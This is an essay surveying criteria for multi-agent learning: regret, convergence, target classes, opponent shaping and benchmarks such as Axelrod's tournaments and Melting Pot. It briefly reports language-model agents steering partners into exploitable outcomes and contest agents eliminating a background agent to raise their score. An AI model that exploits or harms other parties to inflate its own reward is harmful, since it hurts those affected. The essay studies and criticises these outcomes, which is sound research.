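Suppose a company runs n robots that share a single reward. If π₁ to πₙ are their programs and V is the team's expected total reward, the designer's problem is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n} V(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

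A designer who controls only the first agent has a different problem:

$$\max_{\pi_1} V_1(\pi_1,\pi_{-1})$$

Here π₋₁ stands for the other agents' programs, which somebody else chose and which the designer usually can't see.

Equilibrium adds little to the team problem. Suppose two warehouse robots each choose the left or the right aisle, and the team earns 10 if both go left, 6 if both go right and 0 if they split up. The best joint plan is always an equilibrium, because a robot can't raise its own reward without raising the team's, which is already at its maximum. But both going right is also an equilibrium, and it earns 4 less. Learning robots can get stuck there, since going right has the higher expected reward whenever the partner goes right more than 62.5% of the time. If the best plan takes too long to compute, the designer can install a rougher one that is not an equilibrium, because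 the robots will still follow their programs. Shoham and colleagues point designers of such teams to control theory, which has studied related problems for much longer.

A single agent needs a standard for what counts as a high reward, because the most it can earn depends on how the other agents act. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent can earn at most 5 a round with a partner that always cooperates, but at most 1 with a partner that always defects.

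### Regret and the tit-for-tat player

The oldest proposed standard is regret. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, trace it back at least to work by Hannan in 1957. Let aₜ be the agent's move in round t, bₜ the opponent's move and u the agent's payoff. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

$$R_T=\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a,b_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)$$

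The first sum is for the best single action, and the second is for the agent's actual moves. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, R_T/T, shrinks to zero or below in the long run against every possible opponent.

This guarantee is strong in that it holds even against opponents who are trying to hurt the agent. It also ensures that the agent gets at least its security value, the highest average payoff it can be sure of whatever the others do. The agent's safest mix of moves earns at least that much against any opponent, and the best single action against the opponent's actual moves does at least as well as any mix. Powers and colleagues cite an algorithm by Banerjee and Peng that comes close to no regret within a reasonable number of rounds while observing only its own payoffs.

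The weakness appears when the partner reacts to what the agent does. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat player, who starts by cooperating. If the agent always cooperates, it scores 3 a round, or 300 in total. The partner also cooperates in all 100 rounds, and defecting against each of those moves would have scored 5, or 500 in total. The agent's regret is therefore 200.

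An agent that really had defected every time would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its regret would have been zero, because the partner would then have cooperated once and defected 99 times, and defecting is the best reply to those moves.

| Agent's play | Points earned | Best fixed action against the recorded moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 500 | 200 |
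| **Always defect** | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| **Cooperate 99 times, then defect** | 302 | 500 | 198 |

The figure of 500 describes an outcome that could not have happened. The partner cooperated 100 times only because the agent did, so bₜ depends on the agent's earlier moves. The formula changes the agent's move in every round but leaves the partner's moves as they were. By this measure, the agent with the fewest points did best.

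Powers and colleagues explain that the standard came from the study of large populations, where ignoring one's own influence does little harm. Erev and Roth use the example of drivers choosing a route. The standard is also hard to apply outside repeated games. In a stochastic game, a different move could have led to a different situation, in which the opponent's recorded moves may not have been possible.

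One remedy is to compare the agent with better strategies, taking into account how the opponent would respond to them. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind, Repeated Policy Regret, for opponents whose strategies depend on the history of play. When the comparison includes the partner's reactions, constant defection earns 104, less than the cooperator's 300, so the cooperator has no regret relative to it. The best plan against tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which earns 302, only 2 more than the cooperator gets.

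Anyone with a list of the moves and the payoff table can calculate ordinary regret. The new kind is harder to calculate because it also depends on how the opponent would have reacted to moves the agent never made, which the list does not include.

### Must a good learner settle down?

In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two conditions, which Shoham and colleagues believed to be the first formal criterion for multi-agent learning in AI. The conditions concern stationary strategies, which use the same probabilities in every round whatever has happened before. In the notation used here, πᵢᵗ is the learner's strategy in round t, π₋ᵢᵗ is the other players' strategies, and BR is the set of best replies in a single round.

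$$\text{Rationality: if } \pi_{-i}^t\to\pi_{-i},\ \text{ then } \pi_i^t\to\pi_i \text{ for some } \pi_i\in BR(\pi_{-i})$$

$$\text{Convergence: } \pi_i^t\to\pi_i \text{ for some stationary } \pi_i$$

The first condition requires a learner to end up playing a best reply if its opponents settle on fixed strategies. The second requires the learner itself to settle on a fixed strategy. No learner can meet both conditions against every possible opponent, so Bowling and Veloso required convergence only in self-play. Together, the conditions imply that copies of the learner reach a Nash equilibrium, since each copy settles on a best reply to the others.

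Bowling and Veloso's algorithm met both conditions in games with two players and two actions each. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) used AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") to extend the result to all repeated games. The algorithm adapts to the other players while they appear stationary, and otherwise switches to an equilibrium strategy it calculated in advance.

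Conitzer and Sandholm defended the conditions as minimal requirements. The first is hard to fault on those terms, since a learner that cannot find a good reply to an opponent who never changes is unlikely to cope with one who does. But the conditions guarantee nothing if even one opponent keeps changing strategy, or if the learner faces a mixture of copies of itself and stationary players. Powers and colleagues point out that a clever opponent can exploit this gap, and that Chang and Kaelbling had already demonstrated such an attack on a related family of learners. The conditions also describe only the long run, so a learner could lose for a million rounds and still satisfy them.

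The convergence condition is also too strong, because it rules out some good strategies. Tit-for-tat never settles on fixed probabilities, since its next move depends on its partner's last one. A learner that considers only stationary opponents has to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is the best reply to all of them. Against tit-for-tat it then earns 1 per round, when always cooperating would have earned 3.

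The same thing happens in chicken, where the payoffs are 3 for daring alone, 2 for both yielding, 1 for yielding alone and 0 for both daring. If two copies settle on an equilibrium with the same probabilities, each dares half the time and averages 1.5. If they take turns daring, each averages 2, but neither ever settles on fixed probabilities.

Bowling later tried to address the gap with an algorithm, for games with two players and two actions each, that has no regret and also converges in self-play. It has some protection against opponents who keep changing. But a no-regret learner still has to defect against tit-for-tat, so the algorithm does not recover the missing 2 points a round.

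### A target class and a safe minimum

Powers and colleagues thought that these criteria constrained how an agent plays too much, when the designer mainly cares about its payoff. Their own criterion, which strengthens the three-part test that Powers and Shoham published in 2005, is based on payoffs. For two players, V is the agent's average payoff, V_BR is the average payoff of the best reply to its actual opponent, SV is the security value and ε is a small margin of error.

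$$\text{Opponent in the target class: } V\ge V_{BR}-\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{Any opponent: } V\ge SV-\varepsilon$$

In self-play, the outcome must also be Pareto-optimal for the copies. The agent has to meet these requirements with high probability after an initial exploration period.

A target class is necessary because no agent can do its best against every opponent. Suppose one opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the agent defects once and then defecting forever, while another cooperates until the agent cooperates once and then defects forever. The best reply to the first earns 3 a round, and the best reply to the second earns 5. The agent has to make its opening move before it knows which opponent it has met, and a wrong guess leaves it with at most 1 a round from then on.

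Powers and colleagues deal with this by comparing the agent only with what it can still achieve after the exploration period. This makes the criterion possible to satisfy but also lenient, since an agent that provokes the first opponent while exploring, and then earns 1 a round forever, still meets it.

Chang and Kaelbling's *Hedged learning* (2005) takes a similar approach. The agent keeps several models of its opponent, plays optimally if one of them is right and does reasonably well if none is. They considered this the best a non-cooperative agent could achieve, given an earlier proof that no algorithm is optimal against all possible opponents.

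The same behaviour can pass or fail depending on the target class. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat passes if the class contains only stationary opponents, because tit-for-tat is outside the class and the agent receives its security value of 1. It fails if the class contains opponents that remember the last few rounds, because tit-for-tat is then in the class and the agent needs a payoff of nearly 3. Powers and colleagues built algorithms for both classes.

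The agent designed for stationary opponents first looks for other agents of the same design. To do this, it plays one move for a fixed number of rounds and then a different move for the same number. With two possible moves and ten rounds of each, a stationary player has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing this sequence by accident. If all the other players turn out to be stationary, the agent plays the best reply to them. If some appear to be of the same design, it tries to coordinate with them, and if they fail to cooperate, it falls back on the strategy that guarantees it a minimum payoff. The exploration period grows only polynomially with the number of players and actions.

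When the copies coordinate, they choose the plan with the highest total payoff, provided each gets at least its security value. This rule maximizes utilitarian welfare subject to a minimum payoff for each player, even though the agent's stated purpose is to earn as much as possible for itself. A company might accept the rule on practical grounds, because someone has to choose among the Pareto-optimal plans and copies share the gains on average. But this reasoning applies only to partners that follow the same protocol, and a rival company may have chosen a different welfare function.

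The criterion also conflicts with the requirement that learning rules be in equilibrium. In chicken, an agent can secure 1 by always yielding. If it must get nearly that much against any opponent, it has to yield almost every time to a player who always dares, which gives that player nearly 3. Two copies of the agent that share the gains efficiently cannot both average that much, so at least one would do better by always daring. Brafman and Tennenholtz's equilibrium prevents this through punishment. In chicken, the other player dares back for as long as the deviator persists, leaving both with 0. An agent that must never fall below its safe minimum cannot threaten to do this.

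Powers and colleagues discuss the worry that someone who knows the algorithm could design a program to take advantage of it. They answer that this may be harmless where cooperation is possible, because it could lead the other program to coordinate, and that the security value protects the agent elsewhere. But the security value offers little protection in chicken, because it is all that a bully leaves its victim.

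### A hierarchy of goals

A designer chooses a learning rule for an agent whose environment consists of learning rules that other designers chose in the same way. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *A hierarchy of prescriptive goals for multiagent learning*, call this a symmetry between the problem and the solution. Researchers who study self-play adopt this symmetry by assuming that the other agents use the same rule. Those who minimise regret assume nothing about the other agents, which breaks the symmetry and means they can guarantee only a limited payoff.

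Zinkevich and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy between these positions, from basic regret minimisation towards the payoffs that agents could guarantee themselves if they could also guarantee convergence to an equilibrium. The hierarchy is helpful because it presents the earlier criteria as different trade-offs rather than rival definitions of success. A designer who assumes more about the other agents can demand a higher payoff but loses the guarantee if the assumption is false. Which assumption to make depends on who the other agents are, which a designer cannot learn from theorems about learning rules.

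### Advice to one side

Negotiation researchers had met the same difficulty twenty years earlier. Game theorists had studied bargaining among what Howard Raiffa called "impeccably rational, supersmart people". Raiffa, who later helped to separate prescriptive from normative work on individual decisions, wanted to give one negotiator the best available advice for dealing with people as they are, and published *The Art and Science of Negotiation* in 1982. Tsay and Bazerman (2009), in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, describe his approach as prescribing for one party, which calls for descriptive research on the other. Kadane and Larkey recommended much the same to game players, also in 1982.

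The adviser's estimates of what the other side will do have to come from evidence about people. For example, Tsay and Bazerman cite a finding that people prefer a deal that gives each side 7 dollars to one that gives them 8 and the other side 10. Suppose a client can propose either the even deal or the uneven one, with the client getting the 10 dollars, and neither side gets anything if the other party refuses. An adviser who assumes that the other party cares only about money will recommend the uneven deal, because the other party would rather have 8 dollars than nothing. An adviser who knows about the finding will want to know how often people refuse such offers. If the other party is sure to accept the even deal, the uneven one earns the client more on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 70%.

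Negotiators tend to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, so they overlook trades that would benefit both. They also value a concession less once the other side has offered it. A client who offers a good trade therefore can't count on a rational reply.

The adviser also needs to understand the client, who may be overconfident. In one negotiation class, 68% of the students expected their results to be in the top quarter. A programmer has an easier job because a program can carry out advice that a person would find unnatural, but the programmer still needs a description of the other side. James Sebenius's review *Negotiation Analysis* (1992) states the general principle that advice to one side need not assume that the others are fully rational.

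Raiffa's approach therefore makes the descriptive aim part of the prescriptive one. In Powers and colleagues' terms, the designer uses descriptive research to choose the target class. A trading program that will face people needs a class based on how people trade, and one that will face other programs needs a class based on evidence about those programs. Such evidence can go out of date. If Raiffa's advice becomes popular, a negotiator will increasingly meet people who have read it too, which brings back the symmetry that Zinkevich and colleagues describe.

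### Sandholm's reply

Tuomas Sandholm, who had developed AWESOME with Conitzer, joined the 2007 exchange with *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (Sandholm, 2007). He slightly refined the list of five aims and warned against treating it as rigid, since people can do senseless work within a sensible aim and other sensible aims may appear. On the computational aim, he agreed that direct methods are often more efficient than learning. Learning is useful mainly when nobody knows the rules of the game, or when no direct method exists for that kind of game.

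Sandholm wanted researchers with prescriptive aims to state what they require of an algorithm and let those requirements guide its design, whether or not it learns as people or animals do. This is compatible with Raiffa's advice, because the designer has to describe the opponents accurately but can build an agent that is nothing like them. Sandholm also thought that researchers studying non-cooperative settings should increasingly treat learning itself as strategic. How an agent learns affects what the others learn, so a designer should choose its learning method with that effect in mind.

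### Shaping another learner

The best-known attempt to do this is LOLA, the opponent-aware learner that Foerster and colleagues introduced and published in full in 2018. Its successors go by the name of opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise its own return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead raises

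$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big),\qquad \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here Δθ₂ is the next step the other agent will take to improve its own return, which depends on θ₁, and η is the size of that step.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a general form of this calculation. Let h be whatever internal state the other agent updates as it learns, and J₁ the shaping agent's own objective. Then

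$$\nabla_{\theta_1}J_1=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\theta_1}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_{\theta_1}h)^{\top}\,\nabla_h J_1}_{\text{shaping}}$$

In LOLA, h is all the parameters of the other agent's strategy. In the 2026 method, h is the other agent's belief, which is much smaller and changes according to a known formula.

A simple case of the prisoner's dilemma shows how the two terms can conflict. Suppose the shaping agent copies its partner's last move with probability c and otherwise defects, while the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Their average payoffs are

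$$V_1=1+4q-cq-cq^2,\qquad V_2=1+(4c-1)q-cq^2$$

At c = ⅓ and q = ½, the direct term for c is −0.75, because copying a partner who sometimes cooperates means giving up chances to exploit it. An ordinary learner would therefore copy less. But copying more increases the partner's reward for cooperating. If the partner's step size is 0.1, each unit of c adds 0.3 to the partner's next value of q, and each unit of q is worth about 3.33 to the shaping agent. The shaping term is therefore +1, which brings the total to +0.25, so the shaping agent copies more.

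The calculation assumes a partner that improves its own return in small steps and does no shaping itself, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong about each other. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA can even push agents away from a stable point where ordinary learners would stay. The COLA method tries to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Another method, stable opponent shaping, combines LOLA with a more stable learner and, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence.

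LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead, and its estimates are noisy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts it with a second family of methods, which includes Model-Free Opponent Shaping by Lu and colleagues. These methods treat the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game. The shaping agent plays that game many times and learns by trial and error which behaviour works best after the partner has adapted. Unlike LOLA, it doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning rule, but it needs many practice partners that learn as the real one will.

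Every shaping method has a target class, in Powers and colleagues' sense, even if its designers do not name one. LOLA's target class is simple learners with a known step size, and LOLA does not guarantee a safe minimum payoff against other opponents.

### Whose reward counts as success

LOLA's objective is the agent's own return, but researchers often present its success as a gain for both players. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can learn strategies with socially optimal outcomes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That result comes from self-play, where both agents use the same learning rule and usually end up with the same payoff. A high payoff for one agent then usually means a high total for the pair, so the experiment cannot show whether LOLA is good at increasing the agent's own return or the pair's total.

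They differ in the copying example. Suppose the shaping agent chooses c once and waits for the partner to find its best reply. If c is 1, the agent plays tit-for-tat, the partner learns to cooperate and both earn 3. If c is only ½, the partner still learns to cooperate fully. The shaping agent then exploits it every other round and averages 4, while the partner gets 1.5, which is better than the 1 it would get by always defecting. The total falls from 6 to 5.5. An agent that cared only about its own reward would choose c = ½.

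In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, language-model agents steered their learning partners into exploitable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In games where the players' interests were closer, the same kind of shaping improved coordination and raised the joint payoff. The shaping agents succeeded at the same task in all these games, and whether their partners benefited depended on the payoffs.

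A more recent method looks at first as if it includes concern for others. *Advantage Alignment*, by Duque and colleagues (2025), works with advantages, which measure how much better a move is than the agent's average from the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula. For two agents, i and j, agent i replaces its own advantage Aᵢ in round t with

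$$A_i^{*}(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t)$$

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets records how well things have recently gone for agent i. If they have gone well, the agent gives itself credit for moves that help agent j, and if they have gone badly, for moves that hurt agent j. Take γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a move that costs agent i 1 and gives agent j 3. After a single earlier round with an advantage of 2, the move scores about 3.9. If the earlier advantage was −2, the same move scores about −5.9.

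A utilitarian agent would add Aⱼ with a weight that did not depend on how others had treated it. The formula instead produces reciprocity, and it includes agent j's payoff because helping or hurting agent j changes what agent j does next.

The 2026 work applies this method to companies and investors in a simulated economy with climate risk. The goal there is collective, so the test is how the whole economy fares, including anyone harmed by the companies' choices. An investor deciding whether to use the method would instead need to know its own return when it faces the investors it expects to meet. Because an agent can raise its own return by taking from a partner, an experimenter who wants to answer both questions has to report each agent's payoff separately and pair the shaping agent with partners other than copies of itself.

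## What tournaments and game benchmarks measure

The best-known test of strategies against partners they were not built with is a pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of luck (Tesfatsion, 2003, *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*). Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest program, had the highest average score.

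Axelrod then published the results and invited entries for a second tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. The designers of the 62 entries knew what had happened in the first tournament. They no longer knew how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round.

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament on total points without outscoring any opponent in a match. It defects only after the other player has defected, so it can never get the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator more often than its opponent does. If Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat could at best have drawn every match, while a program that always defects would have been unbeaten, because it never scores less than its opponent.

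### One result, three lessons

Axelrod presented his report on the first tournament, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), as a "primer" on how to play the game well. Later writers also took the result as advice. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* concludes that people who want to benefit from a prisoner's dilemma should follow a strategy similar to tit-for-tat.

Others took tit-for-tat as an explanation of cooperation that already exists. Axelrod used it to account for informal truces between British and German units in the First World War. An SFI Press reading list includes a 2020 paper on the evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria. A review in the *Peace Calendar*, a peace-movement publication, gave the strategy a moral reading, presenting it as a way to build trust in which one begins by cooperating and then rewards or punishes the other side as it deserves.

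Axelrod's tournaments directly support only his advice, and only for someone competing against a similar set of programs. Explaining trench warfare or bacteria requires evidence about soldiers or bacteria. Drawing a lesson about good conduct requires a standard of what is good for everyone affected, and Axelrod's scores counted only each program's own points.

The game theorist Ken Binmore attacked the wider claims in a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod's 1997 sequel to the book that made the tournaments famous. Game theorists had known from the folk theorem since the early 1950s that repetition can sustain cooperation, so Axelrod had not discovered this. Binmore credited him instead with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among the many equilibria of a repeated game.

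Axelrod had simulated evolution by letting programs that scored well become more common in the next generation. Tit-for-tat became the most common program, but Binmore notes that it made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. The economist Bruce Linster later varied the starting population systematically, and tit-for-tat became the most common program only about a quarter of the time. When Linster started instead with all 26 of the simplest strategies, which have at most two internal states, grim trigger often took over more than half the population. Axelrod had named forgiveness as one of tit-for-tat's strengths, but grim trigger never forgives.

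In much longer simulations by Daniel Probst, strategies that open by cooperating did well at first but eventually lost to what Binmore calls "mean machines". The simplest of these defects until its opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. This is the Pavlov rule from the first section, except that it opens by defecting. Two copies both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so they lose little by the opening defection. Against a partner that always cooperates, the mean machine keeps defecting and earns 5 every round. Binmore adds that the soldiers in the trenches did not start out being nice to each other, so a strategy that opens by cooperating cannot explain how their truces began.

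These objections are strong against the claims that tit-for-tat is best in general or that evolution must produce it, but they do not affect the tournament result itself. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) checked that result in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They got the surviving 1970s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, with an average score of 2.878 a round. A program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won another 31%, with an average of 2.861. Axelrod had run the second tournament only once, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program might have won and become the famous one.

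Knight and colleagues also added many newer strategies. They found that the original field had especially favoured tit-for-tat, which is hard to beat while the original entries make up most of the competition. Several forgotten entries did well in more varied fields and when moves sometimes went wrong. Tit-for-tat is known to handle such mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident interrupts them. Borufsen's program mostly played tit-for-tat but included a way out of such cycles.

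### Four kinds of measure

A tournament score is one of several ways to measure agents in a game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches each common measure to the kind of solution a researcher wants.

The first kind is distance from equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, let v be the payoff that the first player gets in equilibrium. The exploitability of that player's strategy π₁ is the amount it can lose, relative to v, against the most damaging opponent:

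$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi_1)=v-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. A player who always throws rock loses every time to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1, which is what an opponent gains on average by always throwing paper. A player who throws each shape a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

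NashConv extends the idea to games with any number of players and any payoffs. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply while the others stay as they are:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\Big]$$

The result is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a large game nobody can calculate the best reply, so researchers train a new agent against the fixed strategies and measure how much it gains. That estimate may be too low, because the new agent may not find the best reply. Both measures suit the computational aim of finding an equilibrium and the normative aim in the equilibrium sense.

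Joint reward, the total that all the agents receive, is a suitable measure for a designer who controls a whole team. It also measures welfare, if one accepts the utilitarian rule and counts everybody affected. The total is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Garrido-Merchán recommends using the total that a central planner could achieve in the same game.

A designer who controls one agent needs to know how much reward it earns with unfamiliar partners. Cross-play tests this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Suppose two agents each earn 1 if they pick the same colour and 0 otherwise, and each training run settles on red or blue at random. Every agent scores 1 with its training partner, but agents from different runs score 0.5 on average. A stricter test uses partners who come from a separate source and whom the agent never met in training.

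The last kind is relative ranking. Systems such as Elo, which chess federations use, turn match results into a single rating for each player. A single rating can mislead when strategies beat one another in a circle. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player always makes the same choice, the highest rating goes to whoever meets the most opponents they can beat. A method called α-rank makes the circle visible. It simulates a population that moves from each strategy to more successful ones, and ranks strategies by how much time the population spends on them.

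Researchers often report none of these, only a learning curve of each agent's reward in self-play. Garrido-Merchán objects that, unless the players share a payoff, reward against training partners measures the pair rather than either agent. The remedy is to state a target first, then choose a measure that fits it. This is good advice, but it leaves the choice of target to the researcher. Garrido-Merchán considers the 2007 critique by Shoham and colleagues still unanswered. The scheme also has no entry for the descriptive aim.

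### The same strategies under different measures

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much depends on the choice. The figures below are payoffs per round for three strategies: always defect, tit-for-tat and always cooperate. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each round counts 10% less than the one before.

| | NashConv, paired with a copy | Joint payoff, paired with a copy | Own payoff against a constant cooperator | Own payoff against a constant defector |
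|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The first two columns quantify the contrast from the first section between defectors who are in equilibrium but earn little and cooperators who earn more but are not in equilibrium.

Tit-for-tat does well in both columns, but only if the players are patient. The most tempting way to deviate against it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That is no better than steady cooperation when

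$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}\le\frac{3}{1-\gamma},\quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma\ge\tfrac{2}{3}$$

Grim trigger needed a discount factor of only ½ because it never resumes cooperation after a defection. If γ is 0.6, each tit-for-tat player could gain 0.125 a round by alternating between defection and cooperation, so the pair's NashConv is 0.25, although their joint payoff is still 6 a round.

Against partners that always cooperate, constant defection scores highest, with 5. A designer who expects the agent to meet only such partners, and cares only about the agent's own reward, should choose constant defection. In a tournament, the winner depends on who else enters. If one copy of each strategy enters and plays all three, including itself, constant defection averages 2.47, tit-for-tat 2.3 and constant cooperation 2. If a second tit-for-tat program enters, tit-for-tat rises to 2.48 and constant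 defection falls from first to last, with 2.2.

The ranking of learning algorithms also depends on how they are scored. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2012) compared five algorithms on eight criteria and found no clear winner. In two-player games where the players disagreed about the best outcome, the algorithm with the highest joint payoff was one that estimates how its partner's moves depend on its own. It also reached an equilibrium least often, in 85% of runs. An algorithm that learns faster when it is losing reached equilibrium most often, in 90% of runs, and a third, Nash-Q, earned the highest payoff for itself. The differences in payoff were small, and a researcher could have presented any of the three as the best by choosing a criterion after seeing the results.

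### Melting Pot

Axelrod's entrants played against unfamiliar programs because other people had written them. Recruiting people to write opponents for every new test is slow. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) instead uses learning programs to produce the unfamiliar players. Melting Pot is a collection of video-game-like worlds for two to sixteen players, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the orchard game and Clean Up from earlier sections.

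Each test scenario has two parts. The "substrate" is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The "background population" consists of agents that the researchers have already trained to behave in particular ways. In Clean Up, for example, some of these agents clean the river only when others are cleaning. Developers can train their own agents, called the "focal population", in the substrate for as long as they like. But these agents first meet the background population in the test, and they cannot train further once it starts. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

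Leibo and colleagues explain the design with the example of a self-driving car maker that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to pick up local conventions. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one focal agent, to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

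The score is the average reward of the m focal agents:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}}R_i$$

The background agents' rewards do not count toward the score. The researchers rescaled each score so that the worst agent they tested got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was often an agent that moved at random, and the best was often one trained directly on the test scenario.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and in a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards during training. The prosocial agents scored lower overall. Some had learned to cooperate only with other cooperators, so defectors exploited them in the test. The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The ranking reversed when the researchers measured the background agents' rewards instead, because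 those agents earned more on average alongside prosocial agents.

*CoDreamer* (2024) uses the same worlds to test whether agents work better together if they can communicate. It adds all the agents' rewards into one shared reward and leaves out the test scenarios, because it studies cooperative performance rather than behaviour towards strangers. A result "on Melting Pot" can therefore concern either a team with one designer or a group of agents among strangers. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) proposes software that keeps the evaluation criterion separate from the rewards the agents learn from, which would make such choices easier to see.

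### Does a high score show cooperation?

A 2023 contest tested cooperative intelligence, which its organisers defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, agents would have to cooperate to earn a high average reward, for instance by punishing defectors or coordinating on outcomes that are good for the group.

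*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest in which teams submitted agents for four substrates. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents of 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight teams beat the best previously published method.

The winning team used no learning program and instead wrote rules by hand for each of the four games, including rules for telling focal agents from background ones. Teams whose own agents earned high rewards often left the background agents with low ones, and this was worst among hand-written entries. In one video, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then divide the territory between them. The top two teams also owed their rank to a few games and did badly in others.

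The organisers' formula for social welfare adds up the rewards of all the players, but the contest score averages only the focal agents' rewards. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent could share a territory and earn 3 each. If the focal agents instead remove the background agent and earn 4 each, their score rises from 3 to 4 while the total reward falls from 9 to 8. Leibo and colleagues had proposed the background agents' reward as a secondary measure two years earlier, but the contest did not use it in the ranking. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that ranking the entries on several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour.

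Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, looked for the abilities behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it was supposed to require, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each entry, the team estimated the probability of success when a skill was required and when it was not. High-scoring entries did better than others mainly in scenarios that did not require the skills. Some low-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and on following conventions.

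This fits what the videos show, but it is weaker evidence. Tešić and colleagues inferred an agent's reciprocity from its rewards in scenarios labelled "reciprocity", without checking whether it returned favours. They also used only seven of the sixteen labels, partly because they dropped any that were not associated with lower scores. Some of the seven applied to few scenarios.

The Melting Pot score is a reasonable measure for a self-driving car maker that wants to know how its own fleet will fare among unfamiliar drivers. This goal is close to the non-cooperative prescriptive aim, but for a group instead of a single agent. A high score is evidence of cooperation only in scenarios where agents must cooperate to do well, and the contest's entrants found that many scenarios did not require it. A regulator who wanted to know how the fleet affects other drivers would also need the background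 agents' rewards and some information about how evenly those rewards are distributed.

### Strangers and people

Even when players share a single reward, a program that succeeds in self-play may not succeed with other partners. In the card game Hanabi, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed as a benchmark in 2020, players see everyone's cards but their own, exchange a limited number of hints, and share one score. Programs that train together can invent a private code, in which a hint about a colour might mean "play your newest card". The code works in self-play but confuses a partner who has not learned it, so Bard and colleagues proposed play with unfamiliar teammates as a separate challenge.

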